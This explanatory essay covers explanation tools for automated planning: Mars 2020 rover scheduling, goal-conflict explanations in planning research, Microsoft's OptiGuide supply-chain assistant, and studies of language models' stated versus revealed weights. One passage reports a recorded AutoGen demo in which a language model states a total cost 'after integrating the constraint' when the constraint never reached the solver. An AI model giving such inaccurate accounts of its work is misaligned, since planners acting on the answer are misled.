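*Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) reports that Copilot and Crosscheck were both part of the mission's ground system by March 2021. At first, people still chose the start times, and Copilot only added the sleep and heating. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team also used Crosscheck to understand the constraints on activities that people had scheduled by hand. Crosscheck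 was still the tool for explaining the ground schedule in February 2025, according to *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025).

### Letting the rover change the schedule

Since 5 October 2023, the rover has mainly operated by scheduling its own activities within limits the team sets. Its onboard planner can start an activity early when the previous one finishes ahead of time, and can make a new schedule when something fails. People on Earth cannot approve each change, so the team had to decide beforehand how far to trust the planner.

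*In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, describes the tests of the first release. These covered 154 requirements and included real plans that engineers had adapted from the rover's first 600 Martian days, or sols. The tests revealed 57 anomalies. The engineers corrected the software for some and found workarounds for others, such as a new rule for operators.

In one of several tests of dependencies, activity C required A to succeed and B to finish. An engineer made A fail, and the planner correctly dropped C. Two later activities, D and E, stayed in the schedule because each required only that the activity before it had finished or was not on the schedule. If each had required the activity before it to finish, the planner would have dropped D and E too.

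*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes how the team then introduced the planner gradually. In the first trial on Mars, it controlled the rover for about half an hour and ran only dummy activities. The second trial added sleep, heating and radio contact, and the third was a full sol of real work. More than 150 staff took part in training, and in August 2023 the team held a rehearsal with a nearly identical rover on Earth. The first release could change when activities ran but not their order. The second could also reorder them and add optional ones if time and energy allowed.

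The team also set criteria for going back to the old fixed timetables, which Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) list in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*. They included planning shifts that stayed too long, and any sign of trouble with heating would probably have been enough. By 25 September 2025, according to Chien, the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols, and no anomaly had forced a return to the old system. The team had used the old system only in special circumstances, such as software updates and solar conjunctions, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars.

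The success of the onboard planner makes Crosscheck's explanations less complete, because Crosscheck explains the schedule that Copilot makes on Earth and the rover then reschedules on its own. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports that the rover does this about 16 times per sol on average. Engineers can get a full trace of why the rover dropped an activity by rerunning the onboard scheduling code from the conditions it recorded, but only after the event.

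Copilot's predictions can also be wrong. Its energy estimates are cautious, and Hazelrig and colleagues say that optional activities tend to run on Mars even when the ground model predicts too little energy for them. Chien informally counted optional activities over more than 300 recent sols and found that 96 per cent succeeded. A note citing a lack of energy may therefore explain Copilot's decision correctly but be wrong about what the rover could do. Planners who know this can mark the activity as optional and let the rover decide whether to run it.

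### Whether the priorities were right

Crosscheck reports which constraints failed, but it takes the order of the activities as given. In the example of the rock scan and the drilling, it would show that the scan had taken the arm during the only hour when drilling was possible, but not that the drilling should have gone first. Yelamanchili and colleagues suggest changing the constraints on the failed activity, on the activity blocking it or on others earlier in the order, but they don't suggest changing the order itself.

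The priority numbers determine the order in which Copilot considers activities and are not value weights. Software sets them by rules of thumb, then adjusts them with a "squeaky wheel" method, which moves activities that are hard to fit in forward and tries again. An activity may therefore be near the front even if its scientific value is modest. Gaines and colleagues add that good priorities are hard to set for the onboard planner because a day on Mars can turn out in many ways.

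Copilot treats every activity the planners enter as mandatory, so it does not weigh the activities' scientific value. People have to judge that value beforehand. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021) describes how the operations team must agree on which science activities have priority for the next day. Crosscheck will explain the resulting schedule just as accurately even if they choose badly. A similar tool for the purchasing agent could report that supplier B's delivery and the vaccine order need the same cold-storage bay in the same week, but a manager would still have to decide which should have it.

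Crosscheck also explains only the result of the one order in which Copilot processed the activities. The scan and the drilling could both have fitted if Copilot had processed them in the reverse order. If the scan had also been possible only between 9:00 and 10:00, no order would have worked, yet the note on the drilling would have listed the same two constraints, its time window and the arm. Software has to check all possible plans to tell a planner which activities can never go together.

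## A planner that tells users which goals exclude each other

Rebecca Eifler, Jörg Hoffmann and colleagues have developed software that makes this check. They designed it for tasks in which not every goal can be achieved, such as a delivery round with too little fuel to deliver every package. When the user asks why a proposed plan lacks something, the software shows what they would have to give up to get it.

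*A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for cases where people find it hard to put numbers on their preferences. The method therefore uses no value weights. The software works out which goals exclude each other, and the user decides which matter more.

### How a list of conflicts answers questions

Suppose a truck with 13 units of fuel has three packages to deliver. It has enough fuel to deliver any two of them, but not all three. A plan property is a statement that is either true or false of any given plan, such as "package 0 reaches its destination", "the truck avoids this road" or "package 0 arrives before package 1".

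An exclusion dependency exists between two groups of properties, X and Y, when every possible plan that has all the properties in X lacks at least one in Y. Here, a plan that delivers package 0 can't also deliver both package 1 and package 2. A plan is possible if it stays within the budget and meets any goals the user has made compulsory.

"X excludes Y" means that no possible plan has every property in X and Y together. The software can therefore look for impossible combinations, ignoring any that contain a smaller impossible one. This leaves the minimal unsolvable goal subsets. No plan can satisfy all the properties in such a subset, but if the user drops any one of them, some plan can satisfy the rest. The three deliveries form such a subset. It resembles the conflicting constraints that Crosscheck finds for a Mars activity, but it applies to every possible plan, not just to one scheduling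 order.

With a complete list of these subsets, the software can tell whether the user can have one group of properties together with another. No plan satisfies both groups if their combined properties include a subset on the list. Otherwise some plan does, because any impossible combination can be reduced to a listed subset by removing properties one at a time until removing any more would make it possible. The single subset for the three packages implies six exclusions: each package excludes the other two together, and each pair excludes the third.

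When a user asks why the current plan lacks a property, the software selects the conflicting subsets that contain that property and whose other members the plan satisfies. To get the missing property, the user must give up at least one other property from each of these subsets.

### Two trucks and a road to avoid

*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) uses a larger example. A red truck and a blue truck each have three units of fuel, and driving any stretch of road uses one unit. There are five packages and eleven properties. Six are deliveries (package 4 has two rival destinations), and the other five are preferences about roads, trucks and delivery order.

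These eleven properties produce ten minimal unsolvable subsets. Three of them include keeping the red truck off the road between the café and the packing station.

| Other properties in the subset | What the user gives up to avoid the road |
|---|---|
| Packages 0 and 2 use the same truck | The shared truck |
| Package 4 goes to the post office | That delivery |
| Package 3 goes to the orange house; packages 2 and 3 use the same truck | One of the two |

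Suppose the current plan uses one truck for packages 0 and 2, and the user asks why the red truck does not avoid the road. The answer is that packages 0 and 2 could not share a truck if it did. If the plan also takes package 4 to the post office, avoiding the road would mean giving up both the shared truck and taking package 4 there, because each separately conflicts with avoiding the road. The last row matters only if the plan has both of the properties listed there.

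Delivering package 0 before package 1 appears in none of the ten subsets, so the user can always add it without giving up another property. The subsets also imply that no plan can have more than seven of the eleven properties.

The wording of an answer can still mislead. Eifler and Hoffmann phrase the first conflict as "you can not deliver package 0 and 2 with the same truck". But according to another of their ten subsets, the two packages can share a truck only if package 2 is never delivered to the blue house. A user who accepted the unwanted road in order to deliver both packages with one truck would still be unable to do so. The software computed the conflict correctly, but the word "deliver" implies that both packages arrive, while the property only requires them to use the same truck.

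### Building one alternative plan instead

A planner can also answer "why not?" by making a new plan that includes the user's suggestion and comparing it with the original. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry. In the original plan, Tom drives away from a shelf that holds a pallet, and Jerry fetches the pallet later. This plan takes 20.0 units of time. When the user asks why Tom does not pick up the pallet, the software requires him to do so and replans the rest of the job. The new plan takes 23.5 units.

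In the new plan, Tom lifts the pallet, puts it straight back on the same shelf and drives off as before. Lifting it takes 2 units of time and putting it down takes 1.5, which accounts for all the extra time. The user learns how much time a pointless lift adds, but not whether Tom could usefully have delivered the pallet. Cashmore and colleagues suggest detecting such redundant actions and searching again, or letting the user add further conditions.

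Even a sensible alternative can mislead the user, because it is only one of many. Suppose the truck with 13 units of fuel is due to deliver packages 1 and 2, and the user asks for package 0. The truck can deliver package 0 with either of the others, but if the new plan delivers packages 0 and 1, the user could easily conclude that package 0 rules out package 2. Eifler and colleagues make this point in favour of their own method, which reports what all the alternatives have in common.

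Alternative plans let the user inspect the steps and see the difference in cost, whereas a list of conflicts contains no costs unless someone has defined a property such as "uses at most 100 units of energy". The user can also make suggestions that nobody anticipated. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* by Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), 15 people asked 168 questions about plans, and 75 were about why a plan included a particular action at all. A list of conflicts can answer such questions only if "the plan does not use this action" is already one of the properties. The two methods could work together, which Eifler and Hoffmann name as a question for future research.

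### Whether the answers help people plan

Eifler and Hoffmann first tried their tool on six planning researchers at Saarland University, who knew the method but not the delivery example. Each property was worth between 1 and 3 points, and each person could request up to ten plans to find the highest total. The three who could ask questions all reached 9 points, after 6.3 plans on average. Of the three who couldn't ask questions, one gave up after five plans, and the other two used all ten and averaged 8.5 points.

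A gap of half a point among five people is very weak evidence. The participants' complaints were more informative. Almost everyone first selected an impossible combination of goals, and the tool could not yet explain why it was impossible.

The later version could, and Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, tested it on a much larger scale. They recruited people online until they had 100 for each of three tasks, and gave half of them access to explanations. The tasks were to plan a parent's afternoon of errands and children's activities, deliver packages with limited fuel, and collect and transmit data with a Mars rover. Participants earned £5, plus up to £2.50 depending on the points their best plan scored.

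The average score was higher with explanations in all three tasks, but the strength of the evidence varied. The last three columns show the p-values for the difference in average score after 9, 18 and 30 minutes.

| Task | Properties | Minimal unsolvable subsets | 9 min | 18 min | 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's afternoon | 13 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Deliveries | 15 | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
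| Mars rover | 14 | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

Eifler and colleagues published the scores as curves, without numerical effect sizes, but the p-values allow a rough estimate. With 50 people in each group, a p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation. That is a moderate effect, meaning around 70 per cent of the people with explanations would score above the average for those without. By the end of the rover task, the gap was close to zero.

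The benefit may be somewhat smaller than measured, because the researchers excluded people who had access to explanations but never asked a question, which could have removed less motivated participants from that group only. The points were also a stand-in for real preferences. Software could have used the points to find the best plan directly, whereas the method is meant for people who have not yet decided what they want.

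The rover task had by far the most conflicts, and newcomers seem to have struggled with it. People who had already used the tool for another task did better, but even among them the advantage from explanations was not statistically significant. Participants still rated the explanations 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in every task.

The researchers asked participants who had received no explanations what they would have liked to know. About 16 per cent of the answers described conflicts between properties, which suggests that this kind of explanation comes naturally to people. Another 14 per cent were about rules of the task that a list of conflicts does not cover, such as whether a truck could leave a package somewhere for another truck to collect.

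### Putting the explanations into conversation

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, March 2026) added a chat interface. It uses several copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI language model from April 2025. One suggests questions, another translates what the user types into a formal question, and another turns the formal answer into ordinary language. A conventional algorithm still computes the explanation by finding the conflicts between goals, and the language model only selects and words it.

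The new system also answers "how can I get this?" by using minimal correction sets. Each set is a group of goals that the user could drop to make the rest possible, with none dropped unnecessarily. In the delivery example, suppose the plan has both the shared truck and the post office delivery, and the user wants to avoid the road. The conflicts show that avoiding the road clashes with each of these goals separately. The correction set shows that the user would have to drop both to avoid the road and keep everything else.

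In the study, 131 people had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon, with 19 possible activities and 224 conflicts among them. About half used the chat. The others chose from a fixed set of questions and received answers built from templates.

| | Chat | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached 27 | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average time taken | 13.9 min | 14.0 min |
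| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The chat did not significantly improve people's plans or save them time, but they rated it significantly more helpful and asked half as many questions. However, one typed question, such as whether any other goals would fit, could set off a separate query for each goal. On average, people's 11.4 questions led to 41.7 queries.

In the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the template group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues see this as a sign that people benefit more from the chat when they engage with it. The correlation could also arise because persistent people both ask more questions and plan better. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show how much either interface helped.

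The researchers checked 100 of the typed questions by hand and found that the model had interpreted 91 correctly. In most of the other nine, it either asked for clarification needlessly or mistook a new question for a follow-up and answered without querying the conflict algorithm again. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

More seriously, nobody measured whether the model's summaries were correct. With 224 conflicts, a readable answer has to leave some out, and each omission could hide something the user would lose. Users can catch a mistranslated question because the interface displays its interpretation, but they can't spot a bad summary as easily. The template answers are clumsier, but they list every relevant conflict.

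### The cost of checking every plan

Each additional property doubles the number of combinations, so eleven properties have 2,048 and nineteen have more than half a million. The original algorithm either starts with all the properties and removes them one by one, or starts with none and adds them. At each step, it runs planning software to check whether the combination is possible, unless the answer follows from earlier results.

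In *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (2020), Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues avoid much of this repetition by exploring only once the situations that plans can reach, and recording which combinations of goals occur. They tested the algorithms on 1,517 standard problems, allowing 30 minutes for each and limiting plan cost to three quarters of that of the cheapest known complete plan. The old methods solved 522 problems and the better of the new ones solved 745, still only about half of the total. For more complex properties, such as the order of deliveries, the analysis worked reasonably well with up to four or five properties at a time.

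Answering a single question takes less computation than answering all possible questions, because the software can treat the properties in the question as compulsory and search only for conflicts among the rest. For larger problems, Eifler, Fišer and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Oversubscription Planning with Goal-Conflict Explanations*, save time by considering only plans close to those a trained neural network would choose.

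This shortcut can report conflicts that do not exist, because the plan that would satisfy both goals may lie outside the area searched. It never reports that an impossible combination is possible. One test problem came from Airbus, which has to unload aircraft parts from a Beluga transport plane and move them through storage racks to the factory in the right order. The exact method could not finish on realistically sized versions of this problem. A logistics manager who relied on the shortcut instead might give up a goal unnecessarily. Eifler and colleagues therefore qualify the answer by saying that the goals conflict unless the plan departs further from the network's choices. The manager can then widen the search, which takes longer.

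A long list of conflicts is also hard to read, even when one simple fact explains it. In one card-game problem from the original 2020 work, a player could finish any two of the four suits but never three. The software lists four conflicts, one for each group of three suits. A player who asks why the plan does not finish clubs and spades is told that this would rule out the other suits, which suggests that the limit is particular to clubs and spades. "You can finish only two suits" would be a better answer, but the software does not look for such patterns.

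### Properties that nobody listed

An answer can include only the properties on the list. Suppose the purchasing agent used this method with properties for price, speed and reliability, but none for the vaccine order. If a manager asked for supplier B's faster delivery, the software might answer that only the low price would have to be given up, without mentioning the cold-storage bay.

Users can easily miss this omission because the software sometimes gives positive assurances. When the 2022 tool finds no conflict with the goals that the user has made compulsory, its answer begins "Actually yes". The next plan may still fail to meet other goals, including listed ones that the current plan satisfies by chance. For example, a user who has made only package 0 compulsory could be told that the red truck can avoid the road, and then find that the next plan no longer uses one truck for packages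 0 and 2. If the lost property was not listed, even the next plan's summary would not show the loss.

Users of the full tool can add properties as they go along, and the chat version can turn a sentence such as "never bring kids shopping" into a formal goal. Fouilhé and colleagues switched this feature off during their study so that everyone would face the same problem, and they have not yet tested whether people can use it to fill gaps in the list. Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues suggested in 2020 that software might one day identify the relevant properties automatically. For now, the software can't warn anyone about the vaccine order unless someone has thought to list it.

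The list also leaves out why its goals conflict. In *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts Through Constraint Relaxations*, Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann (2022) trace conflicts to the constraints that cause them, such as limited resources and time windows. For the truck with 13 units of fuel, the most useful answer may be that 16 units would be enough to deliver all three packages. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) covers a related problem, where the user believes a task is possible but no plan exists in the agent's model of the world. The explanation then has to correct the user's understanding of the task.

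## A supply-chain optimiser that answers managers' what-if questions

Software can find out what an alternative would cost by changing the problem and solving it again, as it did for the warehouse robots Tom and Jerry. Microsoft built OptiGuide to do this for planners at Azure, its cloud business, who oversee which servers go to which data centre and when. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) explains how it works.

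The decisions come from a solver, a program that searches for the cheapest plan that satisfies a set of constraints. OptiGuide adds a language model, which translates a planner's question into a change to the solver's inputs. The solver runs again, and the language model describes the difference between the two plans. The solver computes the numbers in this explanation from the same costs and constraints as the original decision, apart from the planner's change, but the accuracy of the translation and the description depends on the language model.

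### One question, step by step

Li and colleagues use the example of a coffee company with three suppliers, two roasteries and three cafés. The cafés need 230 units of coffee. The solver minimises the total cost of beans, roasting and delivery, and its best plan costs $2,470. A user asks what would happen if the company prohibited shipping from supplier 1 to roastery 2.

1. OptiGuide puts the question into a prompt, along with similar questions and the code that answers them.
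2. The language model writes a line of code that requires the amount shipped from supplier 1 to roastery 2 to be zero.
3. OptiGuide checks the code, and the solver finds the cheapest plan that obeys the new constraint.
4. The language model receives the result and writes a comparison with the original plan.

The example is small enough to solve by hand from the published data.

| | Original plan | With the ban |
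|---|---|---|
| Supplier 1 to roastery 1 | 0 units | 80 units |
| Supplier 1 to roastery 2 | 80 units | 0 units |
| Output of roastery 1 | 100 units | 180 units |
| Output of roastery 2 | 130 units | 50 units |
| Cost of beans | $670 | $750 |
| Cost of roasting | $1,130 | $1,020 |
| Cost of delivery to cafés | $670 | $990 |
| Total cost | $2,470 | $2,760 |

The ban costs $290. Most of that is for delivery, because roastery 1 now has to supply most of café 3's coffee, and delivering there from roastery 2 is much cheaper.

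The same method answers "why" questions. If the user asks why roastery 1 buys from supplier 3, OptiGuide forbids that purchase and runs the solver again. The cheapest plan then costs $2,810, so using supplier 3 saves $340. Sometimes no plan exists. For example, if demand doubled at every café, the cafés would need 460 units, but the suppliers can provide only 300.

### Shadow prices

Working out the effect of a small change may not require running the solver again. For some problems, the solver produces a shadow price for each limit, which is how much the objective would improve if the limit were one unit looser. *pyoptexplain* (Fellahi, 2026) gives the example of a factory that earns 40 for each chair and 30 for each table. A chair uses two units of labour and one of material, and a table uses one of labour and two of material. With 100 units of labour and 80 of material, the factory makes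 its maximum profit of 2,200 by producing 40 chairs and 20 tables.

With one more unit of labour, the factory could make two-thirds of a chair more and one-third of a table less. That would add 26.67 and lose 10, so the shadow price of labour is 16.67. The same calculation gives 6.67 for material. Hiring extra labour at 12 a unit is therefore worthwhile.

The shadow price of 16.67 holds only while labour is between 40 and 160 units. At 160, the factory is using all its material for chairs, so more labour would add nothing. If the manager doubled labour from 100 to 200, the gain calculated from the shadow price would be 1,667, but the real gain would be 1,000.

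Yes-or-no decisions cause a more serious problem. In another of Fellahi's examples, a company assigns five tasks to three production lines at the lowest cost. Line A has six units of capacity. Task 3 takes up three of them and task 1 would need four, so task 1 has to go on line B, where it costs 2 more. To calculate shadow prices, the software must treat tasks as divisible between lines. An extra unit on line A would then move another quarter of task 1 there and save 0.5, when in reality it would make room for the whole task and save 2.

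| Change in capacity | Estimate from shadow price | Result of a new run |
|---|---|---|
| One more unit on line A | Saves 0.5 | Saves 2 |
| One less unit on line C | No effect | No plan can fit all five tasks |

Fellahi also queried six optimisation tools for the shadow price in a problem of this kind. Five returned either no value or an error message. The sixth returned 0.0, which a manager could easily take to mean that extra capacity is worthless.

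Most of Microsoft's server decisions are yes-or-no, because a cluster of servers either arrives on a given day or does not. OptiGuide therefore runs the solver again to answer what-if questions. *OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses shadow prices for small changes and new solver runs for larger ones. In one example, a user asks why a plan does not include a steam boiler or a furnace. When the system requires at least one of them, the cost rises from $0.673 million to $1.329 million.

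Even a new run has limited precision. The solver in the coffee example stops once it has shown that its plan is within 0.01 per cent of the best possible cost. On a plan costing $100 million, a difference of a few thousand dollars between two runs could be due to where each search stopped.

### How often the answers were right

Li and colleagues tested OptiGuide on five problems, including the coffee company example, assigning staff and choosing sites for facilities. They wrote templates such as "What if we prohibit shipping from X to Y?" and filled in different names to make sets of similar questions, usually 10 to 30 per set. The language model passed a set only if it answered every question correctly, though it had three attempts when its code failed to run. The table shows the percentage of sets passed, averaged over ten experiments per problem.

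| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 32% |
| Ten from other question sets | 84% | 67% |
| Ten from the same question set | 93% | 92% |

The pass rule was strict, so the share of individual questions answered correctly was probably higher. But the 93 per cent applies to questions that are nearly copies of the examples in the prompt. If an example shows how to ban one shipping route, banning another takes little more than changing the names. For new kinds of question, 84 per cent is the closer estimate. Both language models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

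The scores also depend on how the researchers interpreted their own questions. One template asks what would happen if a café's demand for light coffee increased by a given number, such as 10. The published answer treats the number as a percentage, though the question doesn't mention percentages. For café 3, which needs 40 units of light coffee, a 10 percent increase adds 4 units. A language model that took the question literally and added 10 units would have been marked wrong.

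### Results at Microsoft

The Azure solver chooses a supplier, an arrival date and a place in the data centre for each cluster of servers. It makes a new plan every hour from about 500 megabytes of data. Before OptiGuide, answering one what-if question could occupy more than three operators and an engineer. Li and colleagues reported positive early feedback from planners and engineers, and over 90 per cent accuracy on familiar types of question.

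*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) later reported that the deployed system still used GPT-4 and was about 90 per cent accurate. Planners received answers in minutes instead of days and spent an estimated 23 per cent less time investigating the solver's decisions. One planner said that such questions used to require filing several tickets with the engineering team.

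A large time saving is believable, because each question used to involve many people. The 23 per cent figure is harder to assess, because Simchi-Levi and colleagues do not explain how anyone estimated it, and three of the four worked at Microsoft. They also don't report whether planners made better decisions. At 90 per cent accuracy, a planner who asks ten questions should expect about one wrong answer, and saving time doesn't help if the planner acts on that answer. Microsoft has sensibly limited the system to the most common what-if questions and shows planners which types it supports.

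### Questions that go wrong on the way to the solver

Some questions have several meanings. Li and colleagues give the example of asking whether a cluster could arrive "fifteen days earlier", which might mean earlier than the planned date, the deadline or today. Simchi-Levi and colleagues mention a user who wants to use a factory "better", which could mean at lower cost, with higher output or with a steadier workload, and each would lead to a different plan. They suggest training users to be precise or having the software ask for clarification.

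A correct translation can also fail to reach the solver. AutoGen, a toolkit for combining several language-model agents, includes a new version of OptiGuide with a recorded run from February 2024. In it, the user asked the same question about supplier 1 and roastery 2. The language model wrote the right constraint and a second model approved it as safe, but a programming mistake inserted another copy of the original program where the constraint should have gone. Every run in the solver's log has 11 constraints, although the ban should have added a twelfth.

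The language model's answer nevertheless gave a total cost of $2,470 "after integrating the constraint". The model didn't have the original cost for comparison, but a manager who remembered it would have concluded that the ban added nothing to the cost. The safety check could not catch the error because it tested only for malicious code. Checking that the new plan shipped nothing from supplier 1 to roastery 2 would have exposed the error.

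This was a demonstration, not the system Microsoft's planners use, but Li and colleagues also saw code that ran smoothly and was completely wrong. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found similar errors when three language models built interactive tools to answer what-if questions about data. Between 17 and 45 per cent of the tools did not work at all, depending on the model. Those that worked often looked plausible but misrepresented the question's objective (in up to 77.5 per cent of the relevant cases) or its constraints (up to 58.2 per cent).

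Building a whole tool is much harder than adding one constraint, so these rates should not be applied to OptiGuide. Gathani and colleagues tested a remedy that could help with both tasks. The language model first wrote a structured description of the question, and software then built the tool from it. About 52 per cent of the descriptions were correct at first and 80 per cent after targeted repairs. A planner could check such a description before trusting the answer.

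Other systems give the language model less to write. OptiChat has prewritten functions for common requests and generates code only for the rest. *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026) likewise combines fixed workflows with support for open-ended questions. *ORPilot* (2026) proposes separating changes to the data, such as a higher price, from changes to the rules, such as a new cap on one supplier's share. Software can make the data changes and rerun the solver without calling a language model.

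### Side effects and missing reasons

The AutoGen version passes only the total cost back to the language model. So even if the ban had reached the solver, a manager would have learned that the ban brought the cost to $2,760, but not that roastery 2 would lose over 60 per cent of its output and stop making light roast. The original OptiGuide also shows a diagram of the new plan. The diagram works well for two roasteries, but a planner could easily miss a side effect among hundreds of data centres.

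Running the optimiser again also shows what changes without explaining why. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, address this by adding to the original problem the requirements that the plan include what the user asked for and be at least as good as the original plan. If no such plan exists, the solver finds a minimal conflicting set of constraints, much as Crosscheck does for a Mars activity. A language model then puts the conflict into words.

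In their example, a student asks why a six-semester degree plan does not put an introductory programming course in semester 4. A compulsory operating systems course runs only in autumn and requires one of two other courses. Both of those run only in spring and require the introductory course. A student who took the introductory course in semester 4 could not take either of them until semester 6, which would leave no autumn for operating systems.

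That answer depends on eight constraints. GPT-4o's explanation mentioned only three when the prompt gave them as a plain list, but all eight when the prompt also showed which constraints were connected. Adding the connections raised the share of reasons included from 64 to 84 per cent across 65 questions about degrees, and from 69 to 85 per cent across 65 about project schedules. Even then, the explanations left out about one reason in six. Explanations with fewer than five reasons were usually complete with either prompt, so omissions are most likely where a decision depends on many others.

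The solver also protects against false assumptions in the question. The introductory course could have gone in semester 3 without making the plan any worse, and the solver correctly found no conflict. A language model given only the data and the finished plan wrongly answered that semester 3 would break the prerequisites of later courses, so a student who believed it would have ruled out a good option.

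Without a solver, language models have also struggled with broader what-if questions. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on 220 open-ended questions about science and society, and the best scored 64.62 per cent. The fluent answers often had gaps in their chains of cause and effect. Such questions have no exact answer to compute, so the score is weak evidence about how models handle supply chains.

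### Factors missing from the objective

A new run can count only the costs in the solver's objective. For Azure, these include the costs of early or late arrival, unmet demand and shipping. If a planner worries about relying too heavily on one supplier but the objective has no cost for that, a new run may correctly show that concentrating orders would save money.

Planners can override the solver by blocking a supplier for an order. If a colleague later asks why the plan does not use that supplier, a new run will show that the block rules it out. The colleague will not learn who added the block or whether the reason for it still applies unless someone recorded that separately. MYCIN's tetracycline rule also left out the reason behind it.

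What-if questions can still help with a factor that the objective leaves out, because they show what avoiding it would cost. A coffee manager who distrusts the route from supplier 1 to roastery 2 can see that closing it would cost $290 and decide whether the extra security is worth that much. But managers have to know about a factor before they can ask about it. If the purchasing agent's solver had no limit on cold storage, rerunning it with supplier A would seem to confirm that B was the right choice, and nothing in the result would point to the vaccine order.

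## Language models asked to state their value weights

People enter a solver's weights as numbers, so software can report them exactly. A language model has no such list, but it will still state weights when a manager asks for them, and its answer may look precise, such as 50 per cent for cost, 30 for speed and 20 for reliability. Researchers check such answers by comparing the model's stated weights with its revealed weights, which are the weights that best explain its choices.

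### Estimating weights from choices

To estimate revealed weights, a researcher asks the model to choose between many pairs of options that differ on the same factors. Software then fits a logistic model to the choices. If *p* is the probability that the model picks option A over option B, then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*d*₁ + β₂*d*₂ + … + βₙ*d*ₙ,

where *d*ᵢ is A's score on factor *i* minus B's, and βᵢ is the revealed weight of that factor. The software searches for the values of β that make the observed choices most probable.

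Suppose a purchasing model repeatedly chooses between a cheap supplier and a fast one. When the cheap one leads by 0.1 on cost and the fast one leads by 0.2 on speed, the model picks each about half the time. The two leads must count equally, so cost has twice the weight of speed. Weights of 6 for cost and 3 for speed would fit, since 6 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.2 = 0, and a difference of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half.

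If the cheap supplier's lead on cost grew to 0.3, the sum would be 1.2 and the model should pick it 77 per cent of the time. If the model picked it 95 per cent of the time instead, both values would have to be more than twice as large, but cost would still have twice the weight of speed. The ratio between the values shows the model's priorities, and their size shows how consistently its choices follow them.

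Suppose reliability has a value of 1. Dividing 6, 3 and 1 by their total gives revealed weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the model's stated weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a reviewer who applies them to the two suppliers from the first example will find B ahead by 0.05, whereas A is ahead by 0.02 under the revealed weights. Because the model's choices vary, it would still pick B about 45 per cent of the time, and the stated weights would then make a nearly even choice look like a clear decision.

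The remaining term, β₀, measures any tendency to pick whichever option comes first. It matters for a model like the one that chose supplier B because of its place in the list. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) included such a term when they tested 20 language models in *AI Revealed Preferences*, and found that several had a large bias towards one position.

All this assumes that a weighted sum describes the choices reasonably well. Freedman and Toni (2026) tested that assumption on four small models, including GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. The models chose between two drugs, two public policies or two software packages, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Every choice involved a trade-off, and the models saw each pair in both orders. Weights fitted to 400 problems predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices on 100 new ones. A rule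 that gave every attribute equal weight was about 11 per cent less accurate. The revealed weights therefore describe a real pattern, although about one choice in five did not follow it.

### A hundred imaginary choosers

A model might report its weights correctly by guessing, without any self-knowledge. For example, most buyers care about price, so "price mattered a lot" is a safe guess. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ruled out this kind of guessing by teaching models arbitrary weights.

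They invented 100 choosers, each with one type of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat and Thor for a refrigerator. Each chooser's options differed on five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100. Macbeth was therefore as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The experiment had three steps.

1. The researchers trained two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each chooser, or 5,000 in all. The examples showed the options and the choice, but never the weights.
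2. Each model made 50 new choices on behalf of each chooser, and the researchers estimated its revealed weights from them. These correlated closely with the intended weights (0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini), so the training had largely worked.
3. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighting the five attributes, without letting it state a decision. They asked ten times for each chooser and averaged the answers.

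The last two steps took place in separate conversations, so a model could not work out its weights by rereading its choices. The table shows the correlation between the stated and revealed weights, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Stated weights from | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, which had not seen the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
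| The same model after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row compares the original models' answers with the trained models' revealed weights, and shows that common sense is almost no help in guessing those weights. The second row is therefore good evidence that the trained models could report something about how they chose, even though nobody had told them the weights.

For the third row, the researchers showed each model the correct weights for 50 of the choosers and tested it on the other 50, then swapped the two groups. The models therefore could not succeed by memorising the weights they had been shown.

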